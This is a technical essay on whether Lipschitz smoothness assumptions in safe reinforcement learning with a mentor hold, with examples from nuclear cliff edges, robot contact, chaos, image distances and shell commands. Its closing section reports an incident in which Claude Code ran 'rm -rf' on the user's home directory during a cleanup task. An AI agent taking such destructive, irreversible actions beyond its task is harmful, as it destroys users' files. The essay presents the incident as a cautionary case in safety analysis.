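|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, a)| ≤ L d(x, a) for every state x and action a

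The left side is the difference in safety between two actions in one state. This difference must shrink to zero at least in proportion to the distance as x approaches the region where the mentor takes the other action.

A fog bank that lowers every action's payoff equally doesn't break the guarantee, because the difference between the actions stays the same. The risk of an action that the mentor never takes can also jump without breaking it. For example, a robot may have an emergency release that drops its load, which is safe on some floors and deadly on others. If the mentor never uses the release, the robot's list never contains it, so the robot never uses it without asking.

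If an action becomes dangerous somewhere inside the region where the mentor avoids it, the assumption can still hold, but L must be at least the difference in risk divided by the distance back to the point where the mentor switches actions. If the jump is exactly at that point, the distance is zero and no finite L is large enough. This happens in Plaut and colleagues' hidden interval, where the risk jumps by 1 at both ends and the mentor switches at the same points.

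A better mentor does not necessarily avoid this. In the X-ray example, with invented numbers, suppose the risk of waiting is 0.01 per millimetre of the spot's size, plus 0.2 for any spot above 3 mm, and a biopsy has a fixed risk of 0.025. The safest doctor switches from waiting to a biopsy at 2.5 mm, where the two risks are equal. Just above 3 mm, the risk of waiting is 0.205 higher than that of a biopsy, and the switching point is 0.5 mm away, so local generalization holds with L = 0.41 per millimetre.

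Now suppose the biopsy carries a risk of 0.05. Waiting is safer up to 3 mm, where its risk is 0.03, and more dangerous just above that, where its risk is 0.23. The safest doctor therefore switches at exactly 3 mm. Just above that size, waiting is riskier than the biopsy by 0.18, so no finite L exists. Only the biopsy's risk has changed from the previous case, while the size and location of the jump, the distance metric and the quality of the doctor are the same.

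### A walker near an edge

Suppose the state x is a walker's position on a 100-metre path, and the actions are "forward" and "stop". Walking forward is safe from any position up to 90 m and fatal beyond that. Stopping is always safe. The risk of "forward" is a step function, so it is not Lipschitz.

One mentor says "forward" up to 90 m and "stop" beyond it. Suppose the walker is a small distance η past 90 m. The mentor's action there, "stop", has payoff 1, while "forward", the action borrowed from 90 m, has payoff 0, so L must be at least 1/η. Since η can be arbitrarily small, no finite L works.

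A second mentor says "stop" from 90 − w metres onwards, leaving a buffer of w. If the walker is where this mentor says "stop", borrowing "forward" is harmful only beyond 90 m, which is more than w from every position where the mentor said "forward". If the walker is where the mentor says "forward", borrowing "stop" adds no risk. Local generalization therefore holds with L = 1/w, and no smaller L works. For a buffer of half a metre, L is 2 per metre. So whether the assumption holds depends on both the risk and the mentor, and a mentor who leaves a margin can satisfy it even if the risk is a step.

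In this example the buffer protects the agent better than the theorem guarantees. With the path scaled to length 1, the published threshold for 100 million steps is 0.0001, or one centimetre. The theorem's bound on regret is then 1,480 × 2 × 0.01 ≈ 30, which is uninformative, but the agent's actual extra risk is zero. To walk forward alone from beyond 90 m, the agent would need a listed position within one centimetre where the mentor said "forward". The nearest such position is at least half a metre away, so the agent always asks. More generally, the agent can't make a fatal mistake at the edge as long as ε is smaller than the buffer.

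The agent also can't creep towards the edge. It may walk forward from a few millimetres inside the buffer, but its own uneventful steps do not extend the familiar region, because its list contains only the mentor's actions. An agent that counted its own past actions as evidence would lose this protection.

The first of three difficulties is dimension. In ten dimensions, the published threshold is 19% of the diameter of the state space. If that diameter is 100 m, the mentor would need a buffer of more than 19 m.

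The second is that the agent cannot tell from the mentor's answers how large the buffer is. The answers show that the mentor stops at 89.5 m, but they would be the same whether the edge was at 89.5 m or 95 m. Someone has to ask the mentor about the buffer or measure it separately.

The third is that stopping must be as safe as walking at the point where the mentor switches. Suppose stopping carries a risk of 0.001 because someone is walking close behind. The risks of the two actions then differ by 0.001 at any switching point before the edge, so no finite L exists, and each mistake can add 0.001 to the risk. The buffer still reduces the jump at the switching point from 1 to 0.001, but whether that is small enough depends on the number of mistakes, since 1,480 of them could add up to 1.5. The mentor who leaves a buffer is also slightly less safe here than one who walks to the last safe point.

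### The buffer does not rescue the reward result

The reward guarantee relies on the stricter version of local generalization, in which Plaut and colleagues compare next-state distributions in total variation. A mentor who switches between driving up ramps and taking a detour violates this assumption, and a buffer does not help.

Suppose "forward" moves the walker half a metre and "stop" leaves them in place. The total variation between the two outcomes is then 1 everywhere on the path, so no finite L exists, no matter how far from the edge the mentor switches from walking to stopping. The condition would fail even on a flat field with no edge, as long as the mentor walks in some places and stops in others arbitrarily close to them.

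Randomness in the outcome doesn't fix this. If the walker's next position has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation τ of half a metre, the total variation falls from 1 to about 0.38, but it still doesn't shrink to zero as the starting positions on either side of the switching point get closer together. Using the Wasserstein distance doesn't fix it either, because that distance would be half a metre at the switching point and would be zero only if the two actions led to the same place.

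Plaut and colleagues split regret on reward into two parts. One compares the agent's actions with the mentor's on the states the agent visits, and the other compares those states with the ones the mentor would have visited. The proof uses total variation because the theorem allows any reward between 0 and 1 and doesn't assume that neighbouring positions have similar rewards. Half a metre of displacement could mean a reward of 0 instead of 1, so the proof has to show that agent and mentor end up in exactly the same places with high probability.

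The journal paper assumes a countable set of states "for mathematical convenience", but according to the paper, there is no fundamental obstacle to using a continuous one. If there is a smallest distance between states, a finite L always exists. For positions recorded to the nearest centimetre, L = 100 per metre is enough, but this L gives no useful guarantee. If ε is a centimetre or more, Lε is at least 1, and the theorem allows a single mistake to be fatal. If ε is smaller, the only familiar positions are those the agent has already asked about. On a continuous path, the theorem remains true, but its assumption excludes any mentor who switches between "forward" and "stop" somewhere along the path.

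An encoding would satisfy the assumption if it put a gap between the states where the mentor walks and the states where they stop. If the gap has width G, then L = 1/G works. An agent with ε below G never transfers an action across the gap, because the encoding already separates the two sides by more than ε.

Some situations naturally have such gaps. A driver who brakes at red lights and drives on at green ones is responding to two clearly different states, and a reasonable encoding would put them far apart. The assumption is much less plausible where the mentor responds to a continuous quantity, such as position, slope or the size of a spot. The theorem about reward doesn't cover that case, but the theorem about catastrophe still applies if the mentor leaves a buffer. The agent may still do well there, since a walker who takes one step into the buffer and then asks for help has probably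 lost very little.

### Abstaining without a mentor

Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that has no mentor to ask. It can either *commit*, following a policy it learned earlier, or *abstain*, which always gives reward 0. Committing gives a reward of at most 1 but can lose any amount, so a catastrophe in this model is a huge loss rather than an event with a probability. States are points in n dimensions and arrive independently from a fixed distribution. The origin represents the situations that the earlier policy handles best, and distance from the origin measures how unfamiliar a state is.

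Liaw and Plaut assume that committing has a positive reward at the origin and that its reward is Lipschitz. These assumptions create a safe radius. If r(x) is the reward for committing in state x, then

r(x) ≥ r(0) − L‖x‖

where ‖x‖ is the distance from the origin. Committing therefore beats abstaining everywhere within a distance of r(0)/L. With r(0) = 0.5 and L = 0.1 per unit of distance, the safe radius is 5 units. Farther out, committing may lose something, but the loss can grow only in proportion to the distance.

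The algorithm deliberately commits at some points beyond the safe radius, but always abstains outside a ball of radius ln T around the origin, which is 18.4 units for 100 million steps. It divides the ball into small cubes and commits in each one until the average observed reward there, plus allowances for noise and for variation within the cube, falls below zero. It then abstains in that cube permanently. With the numbers above, a commitment at the edge of the ball can lose at most about 1.34, which later gains can make up for. Liaw and Plaut prove that total regret grows at most like T^((n+1)/(n+2)), ignoring logarithms, plus up to 1 for every state outside the ball. The average regret per step goes to zero but the total does not, which is a weaker goal than the one Plaut and colleagues set for catastrophe.

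Liaw and Plaut also simulated runs of up to 500,000 steps, comparing their algorithm with a standard optimistic one, which keeps trying any option that might still turn out well. The optimistic algorithm broke down when the states came from a Cauchy distribution, which regularly produces extremely distant states.

A jump of unlimited size removes the safe radius. The reward at the origin would give no information about the reward a millimetre away, so the first commitment anywhere else could lose any amount.

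One of Liaw and Plaut's own impossibility results shows the consequence. Suppose every state lies at a distance T from the origin, and the reward for committing is 1 in one world and 1 − LT in another. The agent cannot tell the two worlds apart without committing. If it commits once, it may lose LT − 1. If it never commits, it may forgo a reward of 1 at each of the T steps. Either way, its expected regret is proportional to T in at least one of the worlds.

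The states have to be so far away only because a Lipschitz reward can't fall by an amount of order T over a shorter distance. If jumps are possible, the bad world could have reward 1 up to a distance of 0.01 and −T beyond it. The same argument then works for any distribution that puts a fixed share of states farther than 0.01 from the origin, which includes nearly every distribution of practical interest, so no algorithm could guarantee that regret per step goes to zero.

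A jump of fixed size does much less harm in this model. Suppose the reward in one dimension drops from 0.5 to −0.3 inside a cube. If the cube's average stays positive, the agent keeps committing there and loses 0.3 whenever the state is on the wrong side of the drop. But the cubes are only T^(−1/3) wide, about 0.002 for 100 million steps. If the states have a density of about 1 per unit of distance near the jump, roughly 215,000 of them fall into that cube, or 0.2% of the run. The loss is of the same order in T as the regret that Liaw and Plaut's bound already allows, so the average per step still goes to zero. Even a few dozen such losses would be too many for an agent that had to keep its total risk of catastrophe near zero.

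Liaw and Plaut list rewards that are only piecewise smooth, or not smooth at all, as future work. Their algorithm has to know L in advance, which the mentor-based algorithm does not. Their agent observes its rewards, so it could in principle notice that its value of L was wrong, but it would notice a jump only by committing on the far side of it and taking the loss.

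## Where do sudden jumps in risk come from?

Plaut and colleagues built their hidden interval to prove a theorem, so it doesn't show that real risks jump. But jumps occur in well-understood systems for at least four reasons: equipment has limits, bodies touch or miss each other, small differences grow over time, and some systems can settle only into one of a few final states. Some of these produce true jumps, while others produce slopes so steep that an agent with a coarse familiarity threshold is no better off than it would be with a jump.

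### Engineered limits

A Lipschitz condition rules out such jumps, which nuclear engineers call *cliff edge effects*. The 2022 edition of the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Nuclear Safety and Security Glossary* defines a cliff edge effect as severely abnormal conditions that arise when a small change in some parameter causes "an abrupt transition from one status of a facility to another".

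The parameter may lie inside the plant. *«Cliff Edge Effects» in Safety Justification and Operation of NPP Units* (2022) treats *departure from nucleate boiling* in a nuclear power plant as a cliff edge effect. Water flows past the metal tubes that hold the fuel, and small bubbles form on the hot metal, break away and carry off heat. Above a critical rate of heating, the bubbles merge into a film of steam that insulates the metal, and the metal's temperature can then rise by hundreds of degrees. One per cent more power can therefore ruin a tube that is just below the critical rate, though it makes almost no difference to a tube that is well below it.

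The same paper discusses a second effect, in which impurities and boron compounds settle on the tubes and heat them. Nobody had known about this effect, although the paper concludes that the existing design kept the plant safe. A designer can't make the distance metric account for a cliff nobody knows about, and a mentor can leave a buffer before it only by luck.

The parameter may also be outside the plant. In 2011 a tsunami came over the defences of the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan and knocked out most of its emergency generators. *Evaluation of Design Robustness of Nuclear Installations Against External Hazards* (2024), the engineering firm SGH's summary of an IAEA publication, lists among the lessons that plants need margins large enough to avoid cliff edge effects when natural hazards are worse than those they were designed for.

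Damage can jump suddenly even when its cause changes smoothly. Suppose, as an invented example, that a wall 6 metres high and 100 metres long protects a plant whose generators are in a 3,000-cubic-metre basement. A 5.9-metre flood leaves the basement dry. At 6.1 metres, the usual formula for flow over a wall gives an inflow of about 5 cubic metres per second, which fills the basement in less than ten minutes. The inflow rises smoothly with the water level, but the generators either run or fail, and spare generators in the same basement would fail too.

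### Contact

Robots that walk or handle objects constantly face sudden jumps because forces switch on and off when contact is made or broken. For example, a gripper that would lift a cup by its handle lifts nothing if it closes a centimetre to the side.

Banjanin and Burden (2017), in *Nonsmooth optimal value and policy functions in mechanical systems*, study a robot's *value function*, which here gives the lowest cost the robot can achieve from each starting state. If the cost of a fixed action jumps as the starting state varies, the value function and the best action generally jump too, even though the robot always chooses the best action. If the cost has kinks but no jumps, then under some technical conditions the value function may have kinks but does not jump.

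They then simulated a two-legged robot, seen from the side, whose legs push with different forces depending on which feet are on the ground. The cost function was smooth, combining the squared error in the body's final tilt with a penalty for effort. The value function had a kink for a landing manoeuvre and a discontinuity for a jump off the ground. When one foot left the ground first during the jump, the other leg pushed harder, which delayed its liftoff. The robot therefore ended up at a different tilt if its left foot lifted off first than if its right foot did, however small the difference at the start. Changing the model's parameters did not remove the effect.

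Only the second manoeuvre is a problem for the guarantee against catastrophe. A kink is an abrupt change of slope, and a function with kinks is still Lipschitz if its slopes are bounded.

According to Banjanin and Burden, these effects occur only where two feet touch down or lift off at exactly the same moment. Without dry friction, contacts at separate moments generally leave the cost smooth. Banjanin and Burden advise against ignoring the exceptional states, even though they have zero volume, because the number of smooth pieces between them grows quickly. If n contacts happen almost together in every stride, there can be up to (n!)^k pieces after k strides. With four feet, the same state space can contain up to 13,824 pieces after three strides and about 6 × 10^13 after ten.

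Zero volume gives little reassurance in any case. A single dangerous slope among all possible ramps also has zero volume, yet the delivery robot that learned where its mentor switches drove up about 17 ramps just past that slope. The risk depends on how many states lie close to a boundary, and adding boundaries increases that number.

A foot can also swing low and brush the ground, which engineers call a *grazing contact*. In *Truly Deterministic Policy Optimization*, Saleh, Ghaffari and colleagues (2022) present a method for training robots. Their proof requires the long-run reward to be Lipschitz in the action, rather than in the state. They acknowledge that grazing contacts can leave the Lipschitz constant undefined because the dynamics are discontinuous.

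In the simplest case the outcome is continuous but infinitely steep, which rules out a finite Lipschitz constant. Suppose the foot follows an arc whose lowest point would be a depth δ below the ground, and it accelerates upwards at a. It then hits the ground with a vertical speed of √(2aδ), and the impact removes this speed. With a = 10 m/s², a depth of 1 mm gives 0.14 m/s and a depth of 0.01 mm gives 0.014 m/s, so coming a hundred times closer to a clean miss makes the disturbance only ten times smaller. If the controller also pushes harder whenever it senses contact, the outcome becomes discontinuous.

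Saleh and colleagues did not find the missing constant to be a substantial limitation in practice. They argue that the long-run reward varies little in the small neighbourhood where their method searches. The method also compares actions a fixed step apart, so it always measures a finite slope. For example, it would measure a jump of 0.2 between two actions 0.01 apart as a slope of 20. In their main experiment, a simulated robot leg learned to land upright after a drop, and the learned controller then worked on a real leg.

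This is good evidence that jumps need not stop a robot from improving, but much weaker evidence about catastrophe. A full training run took five billion samples, so the simulated leg could fall any number of times. A finite slope was enough to determine which way to adjust it, but an agent that must never fall needs to know which side of the jump it is on.

### Small differences that grow

Risk can also become very steep when nothing switches on or off. When a 1.5-metre broom balanced upright on its end starts to fall, its tilt grows by half about every 0.13 seconds, so two brooms that start almost identically soon lean very differently.

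Harder and Peitz analyse such systems in *On the continuity and smoothness of the value function* (2024). Their value function is the sum of all future rewards under a fixed policy, with a reward n steps ahead multiplied by γ^n, where the *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. They assume that each step multiplies the distance between two states by at most a factor λ, and that the reward is Lipschitz with constant C.

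Suppose two states start a distance d apart. After n steps they are at most λ^n d apart, so their rewards differ by at most Cλ^n d, and discounting reduces this bound to C(γλ)^n d. The bound shrinks as n grows only if γλ is below 1.

If γλ < 1, the differences add up to at most Cd/(1 − γλ), so the value function is Lipschitz. With λ = 1.5, γ = 0.5 and C = 1, its Lipschitz constant is at most 4.

If γλ is above 1, the sum grows without limit, but it overstates the possible difference in value because two states can't be farther apart than the diameter D of the state space. At worst, they reach this distance after about ln(D/d)/ln λ steps, and their futures are completely different from then on. At that point the discount factor has fallen to (d/D)^β, where β = ln(1/γ)/ln λ, so the two values differ by at most a constant times d^β.

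A function f is *Hölder continuous* with exponent β, between 0 and 1, if |f(x) − f(x')| ≤ A ρ(x, x')^β for some constant A. An exponent of 1 is the Lipschitz case. A smaller exponent allows the function to be infinitely steep at some points, although it still can't jump. The grazing foot has an exponent of 1/2. (If γλ is exactly 1, Harder and Peitz show that every exponent below 1 works.)

Here are the three discount factors from Harder and Peitz's example, with λ = 1.5. The third column assumes two states that start a millionth of the diameter apart, which can take about 34 steps to separate completely.

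| Discount factor γ | Exponent β | Weight of the future after step 34 | How much closer two states must be for a tenfold smaller bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 (Lipschitz) | less than a billionth | 10 times |
| 0.9 | 0.26 | 2.8% | about 7,000 times |
| 0.99 | 0.025 | 71% | about 10^40 times |

In that example, the state is a number x between 0 and 1, each step replaces x with x^1.5, and the reward is x. A system that starts at exactly 1 stays there forever, while a system that starts anywhere else converges to 0. Starting at 0.999999 instead of 1 reduces the value by about 3% if γ is 0.9 and by about 72% if γ is 0.99.

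These are worst-case bounds, and many systems have smoother value functions than the bounds guarantee. But Harder and Peitz construct a continuous-time system that reaches their bound exactly, so improving it requires further assumptions. They also cite an older result about a system in which x becomes 4x(1 − x) at each step. For any γ from 0.5 up to 1, its value function has no well-defined slope at any point.

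A catastrophe is just as bad on step 34 as on step 1, so a discount that makes late catastrophes count for little is hard to justify. As γ approaches 1, the exponent goes to 0 and the bound becomes uninformative. Without a discount, one can still bound how fast the state after n steps changes with the starting state, but that bound is λ^n, which for λ = 1.5 is about 58 after 10 steps, 3,300 after 20 and nearly a million after 34.

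How much of this amplification enters the payoff μ(x, a) depends on what counts as one step. If a step lasts a tenth of a second, a single action amplifies little. If the action is "throw the ball", its payoff covers the whole flight and every bounce. The drawback of short steps is that the payoff may not fall until the moment of impact, when no action can help any more, even though the agent made the impact inevitable earlier.

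If the payoff is only Hölder continuous, a weaker form of the guarantee still holds. With an optimal mentor, the three-step proof of local generalization still works, and a borrowed action lowers the payoff by at most 2Aρ^β instead of 2Lρ. Risk is Lipschitz under ρ^β, which is itself a metric. But covering the space under this metric takes many more points, as many as if the dimension were n/β instead of n. With β = 0.26, one dimension counts as nearly four, and the rough estimate that gave a bound of 0.15 for 100 million steps in one dimension gives about 2.6, which is uninformative. With β = 0.025, one dimension counts as about 40.

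### Boundaries between final outcomes

The broom's tilt after one second changes smoothly with its starting tilt, but the side it eventually falls to switches abruptly at the exact point of balance. If there is a window on the right that the broom could break, the risk of letting go also jumps at that point.

Physicists call a state that a system settles into an *attractor*, and the set of starting points that lead there its *basin*. Anyone who knows the starting point only to within ε can't be sure of the outcome if the point lies within ε of the boundary between two basins. The share of such uncertain starting points follows a power law:

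f(ε) ∼ ε^α

For a smooth boundary, such as the broom's, α is 1, and measuring ten times more precisely leaves a tenth as many uncertain points. If α is 0.5, it takes measurements a hundred times more precise to get the same reduction. For example, if 10% of starting points are uncertain when a robot measures its position to the nearest millimetre, it has to measure to the nearest hundredth of a millimetre to bring this down to 1%. Grebogi, McDonald and colleagues (1983) defined the exponent α and related it to the *fractal dimension* of the boundary, a measure of how intricate it is.

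An exponent below 1 requires a boundary with detail at every scale. Suppose the starting points are the numbers between 0 and 1. In the first round, the middle third leads to a safe outcome. In the second, the middle third of each remaining piece leads to a dangerous one, and the two outcomes keep alternating. After k rounds there are 2^k undecided pieces of length 3^(−k), which together make up (2/3)^k of the range. After ten rounds, someone who can measure to one part in 59,049 still can't predict the outcome for about 1.7% of starting points. The boundary left over is the Cantor set. In its review of the method, *Strong-field gravitational lensing by black holes* (2019) gives α = 1 − ln 2/ln 3 ≈ 0.369 for this set.

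Researchers have found much smaller exponents in simulated systems. In a model of coupled nerve cells, *Final state sensitivity and fractal basin boundaries from coupled Chialvo neurons* (2025) found that cutting uncertainty tenfold takes measurements about 400,000 times more precise, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.18. *Exploring Geometrical Properties of Chaotic Systems* (2024) reports an exponent of about 0.07 for the Hénon map, a standard test case with two variables, where the same cut takes about 10^14 times more precision. McDonald, Grebogi and colleagues (1985) concluded that fractal boundaries should be common in typical dynamical systems. None of these models describes a hazard, so they show that the mechanism is real but not how often it makes an actual risk jump.

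With the familiarity threshold at 0.0001 of the range, and ignoring constant factors, a smooth boundary puts about 0.01% of states within reach of a misleading neighbour, or 10,000 states in a run of 100 million steps. The share rises to 1% (a million states) with α = 0.5 and to about 19% (19 million states) with α = 0.18. However, a human mentor couldn't follow such a rough boundary either and would presumably avoid the whole region, so the agent mostly needs to learn where the region begins.

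### Jumps and steep slopes

A true jump is a fixed change over an arbitrarily small distance, and many apparent jumps don't fit this definition on close inspection. Rubber soles and soft ground compress slightly, so the force on a foot builds up over a short distance. Water 1 cm above the seawall takes about five hours to fill the basement, while water 20 cm above it takes about three minutes. If nobody knows in advance whether the flood will last minutes or hours, the risk rises from 0 to 1 over about 20 cm.

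If risk rises by J over a width s, then L is J/s. Because L is finite, the theorem applies, but L may be too large for the bound to be useful. A mistake adds at most Lε = Jε/s to the risk, and never more than J. The table assumes one dimension, J = 0.2, and the same rough estimate of 1,480 mistakes in 100 million steps. The smaller ε in the last column is the retuned threshold that reduced the bound from 0.15 to 0.0015 when L was 1.

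| Width s, as a share of the range | L | Largest cost of one mistake, ε = 0.0001 | Total bound, ε = 0.0001 | Total bound, ε = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (true jump) | none | 0.2 | 296 | 296 |
| 0.00001 | 20,000 | 0.2 | 296 | 30 |
| 0.0001 | 2,000 | 0.2 | 296 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 20 | 0.002 | 3 | 0.03 |
| 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.00007 | 0.1 | 0.001 |

A slope no wider than ε is as bad as a jump. A slope a hundred times as wide as ε still gives a bound of 3, because there are so many mistakes. The bound falls to 0.1 only when the slope is about 3,000 times as wide as ε.

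The agent may do far better than its bound. With a jump of 0.2, the delivery robot's 17 wrong decisions left it with about a 3% chance of surviving the second half of its run. If the risk instead rises by 0.2 over a width of 0.0001, each of those decisions adds only about 0.002 to the risk, because they all lie so close to the switching point, and the robot has about a 97% chance of surviving. The theorem's bound is 296 in both cases, because it depends on ε and not on how close the learner's mistakes are to the switching point.

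The difference between a steep slope and a true jump also matters in longer runs, because the published threshold ε shrinks as the number of steps T grows. Every finite slope eventually becomes wide compared with ε, while a true jump never does. In many dimensions this takes too long to be useful. A slope 0.01 wide exceeds ε after 10,000 steps in one dimension, but only after 10^22 steps in ten. The 20 cm slope at the seawall is 2% of a 10-metre range of flood heights. In a run of 100 million steps, that is 200 times ε if flood height is the only coordinate. If it is one of ten, ε is about nine times as wide as the slope.

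## Do raw observations or physical measurements give a usable distance?

An agent has to compute distances from what it can sense, and the easiest way is to compare sensor readings directly. A robot with a camera, for example, would compare images pixel by pixel.

A colour image of 800 by 600 pixels is a list of 1.44 million numbers between 0 and 1, three for each pixel. The straight-line distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Researchers also use the *maximum distance*, which is the largest change in any single number, or count the pixels that differ.

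### Light, shifts and small objects

Suppose a car's camera sees an empty road, and then a cloud moves away and each of the image's 1,440,000 pixel values rises by 0.05. The straight-line distance between the two images is 0.05 × √1,440,000 = 60. If instead the light stays the same but a child steps into the road, covering 20 by 40 pixels and changing their 2,400 values by 0.5 each, the distance is 0.5 × √2,400 ≈ 24. By this measure, the child changes the image less than the cloud does.

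No familiarity threshold works for both changes. If ε is above 24, the car may copy "drive on" from the empty road and hit the child. If it is below 24, the car asks for help whenever the light changes. Asking too often only takes up the mentor's time, but the other error can be fatal. The child's small effect on the image also makes L large. If braking is safe and driving on would certainly hit the child, L must be at least 1/24. The largest possible distance between two images is 1,200, so LD is at least 49. For a child farther away, covering 4 by 8 pixels, LD is about 245.

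The maximum distance ranks this pair correctly, at 0.05 for the cloud and 0.5 for the child. But shifting the camera by one pixel moves the edge of a white line over dark asphalt and changes some pixel values by 0.8, so this harmless shift gets a larger distance than the child.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, show the same problem in photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled image collection. Replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changed one photograph by a straight-line distance of 19, yet random noise of the same size was imperceptible. They argue that this must happen in any image collection with small objects, because a small change can cover the object.

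Images can also be far apart in pixels and still have nearly the same effect on a neural network. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) started from the images that most excite single output units of a network and generated very different ones that excite the units about as much. The average distance from the starting image was 271, more than the median distance between two ImageNet pictures. This result doesn't show whether people would see the images as similar. *Robust Nearest Neighbour Retrieval Using Targeted Manifold Manipulation* (2025) notes that searching for the most similar image in pixel space often fails under even minor noise.

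### Digits that people read differently

Tramèr and colleagues measured how small a pixel change can be and still alter what people see. They used MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. For each of 100 images, a program searched the images of other digits for the one closest in pixel distance, allowing small rotations and shifts, and then changed the original towards it. In one version the program changed as few pixels as possible, and in another it could change every pixel by up to a fixed amount. One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand.

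Forty people then classified a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a label other than the original.

| Alteration | Share that people read as a different digit |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| As few pixels as possible (26 of 784 on average, when successful) | 55% |
| Every pixel by up to 0.3, by program | 21% |
| Every pixel by up to 0.3, by hand | 26% |
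| Every pixel by up to 0.4, by program | 37% |
| Every pixel by up to 0.4, by hand | 88% |

They then tested a classifier that was proven to keep the correct label on 87% of the standard test digits under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. It agreed with people on only 63% of the digits that the program had altered by up to 0.4, and on only 12% of those altered by hand. The proof was correct, but it relied on the assumption that a digit keeps its meaning under any change of that size.

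An agent with a familiarity threshold of 0.4 would make the same error, applying the mentor's action for a 3 to an image that people read as a 5. Tramèr and colleagues deliberately searched for such cases, so their percentages don't measure how often one would occur by chance.

They also prove that constructing an *aligned* distance is as hard as solving the whole classification task. A distance is aligned if every image is closer to all images with the same label than to any image with a different one. With such a distance and one labelled example of each class, anyone can label every image correctly by giving it the label of the nearest example.

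Local generalization is a weaker condition that requires only that images needing different actions be far enough apart. Images needing the same action may be far apart too. The discrete distance meets this condition trivially, but the agent then asks about every new image. A distance that removes nearly all of those queries must already group most images by their correct action.

### Standard image collections are well separated

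Another 2020 paper, *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* by Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, seems to show the opposite. They measured the minimum distance between images with different labels in four standard collections: MNIST, small photographs (CIFAR-10), house numbers (SVHN) and a subset of ImageNet. They then compared it with the size of the changes that researchers typically use to test whether a classifier is robust.

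| Collection | Closest pair of training images with different labels | Closest test and training image with different labels | Typical change in robustness tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| ImageNet subset | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

If two classes are 2r apart, a function can change gradually between them. Yang and colleagues construct one by dividing the distance to each class by r. Near the data, this function has Lipschitz constant 1/r, and choosing the class with the smallest value labels every image correctly, even if the image is changed by any amount less than r.

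Separation between classes also implies local generalization. If the mentor takes the same action for all images with the same label, any two CIFAR-10 images on which it acts differently are at least 0.212 apart. Payoffs differ by at most 1, so local generalization holds with L = 1/0.212 ≈ 4.7.

The two papers don't contradict each other. No two MNIST digits with different labels are closer than 0.737, but Tramèr and colleagues produced images that are within 0.4 of a digit but that people read as a different digit. Those images aren't in MNIST, which contains only centred and straightened digits. Yang and colleagues note that they measured only existing images, not every image the world could produce. Standard collections are also quite clean, as they point out, while a car's camera records whatever is on the road.

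Even clean collections had exceptions. The SVHN figures hold only after removing three of 73,257 images, including a duplicate with two different labels, and the ImageNet subset also had duplicates and very noisy images. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) points out that a classifier fitting all its training images must change steeply wherever two images with different labels lie close together. Three images in 73,257 barely affect average accuracy, but local generalization has to hold for every pair, and one image that calls for two different actions rules out any finite L.

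### Separation does not reduce the number of questions

A small L doesn't help an agent that has too many dimensions to cover. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and with that many dimensions and 100 million steps, the published threshold T^(−1/(n+1)) is 0.994. Pixel values scaled between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than 1, so under the maximum distance nearly every image would count as familiar. A threshold of 0.2 would be safe for images as well separated as CIFAR-10's, but then a listed image counts as similar only if all 3,072 of its numbers are within 0.2 of the current ones. A slight shift of the camera is enough to change some of them by more than that.

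Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, calculate how many examples are enough to guarantee robust classification. If some classifier tolerates changes of up to 0.1 in each input value, as CIFAR-10's separation allows, then with 37 × 10^d examples in d dimensions, copying the label of the nearest example is 99% accurate even when each value changes by up to 0.05. For CIFAR-10, that is 37 × 10^3072 examples. Real images fill only a tiny part of the space, so far fewer may be enough.

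However, they also construct a problem that no method can solve robustly with few examples. For 50,000 examples, it has 23 coordinates. The first 22 are each +1 or −1, and each of their roughly 4.2 million combinations has a randomly chosen label. The last coordinate has a tiny value that reveals the label. A learner that reads it is always right, but a tiny disturbance can erase it. The learner then has to know the label of the exact combination, and it has seen at most 1.2% of them. Its accuracy under disturbance therefore averages less than 51%, although a perfect robust classifier exists.

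Any two combinations differ by 2 in at least one coordinate, so they are well separated. An agent that can't rely on the last coordinate could still have to ask about all 4.2 million of them, and one more coordinate would double that number.

Prach and Lampert found a milder version of this in CIFAR-10. They split the images into 3,072 directions, ordered by how much the images vary along each one. The first 16 directions account for about 72% of the variation, and therefore of the average squared distance between two images, but a network given only those reached 43% accuracy on new images. The directions after the first 512 account for about 2% of the variation, and a network given only those reached about 85%. So straight-line pixel distance mostly measures differences that help little in identifying what is in the picture.

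Comparing small patches of an image instead of the whole image reduces the number of dimensions, but it also makes patches with different labels harder to tell apart. *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (2025) analyses a method that labels a pixel by finding a similar small patch in another image. One of two nearly identical patches may belong to an object and the other to its background, so the method can copy the wrong label. Larger patches should separate such cases better, but each added pixel adds a dimension.

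Recent work still treats pixel distance as a poor measure. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, argue that limits on pixel change miss the low-dimensional structure of many real effects. They instead calculate which images a range of physical states could produce. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) examines large image changes that leave a network's label the same, and notes that researchers had not yet applied established methods for measuring human perception to them.

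### Commands

A common distance for text is *edit distance*, the number of single characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one text into another. On Mac and Linux computers, the command `rm -rf ~/plan/` deletes a folder called "plan" in the user's home directory. With one extra space, `rm -rf ~/ plan/` deletes the entire home directory. Reordering three folders in a command like this can take around ten edits without changing what it deletes.

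In December 2025, a user asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to clean up packages in an old project, according to Docker's *coding agent horror stories the rm rf incident*. Willison (2025), a blogger on AI tools, reproduces the command it ran:

`rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`

The last three characters, including the space, turned the deletion of three project folders into the deletion of most of the user's files.

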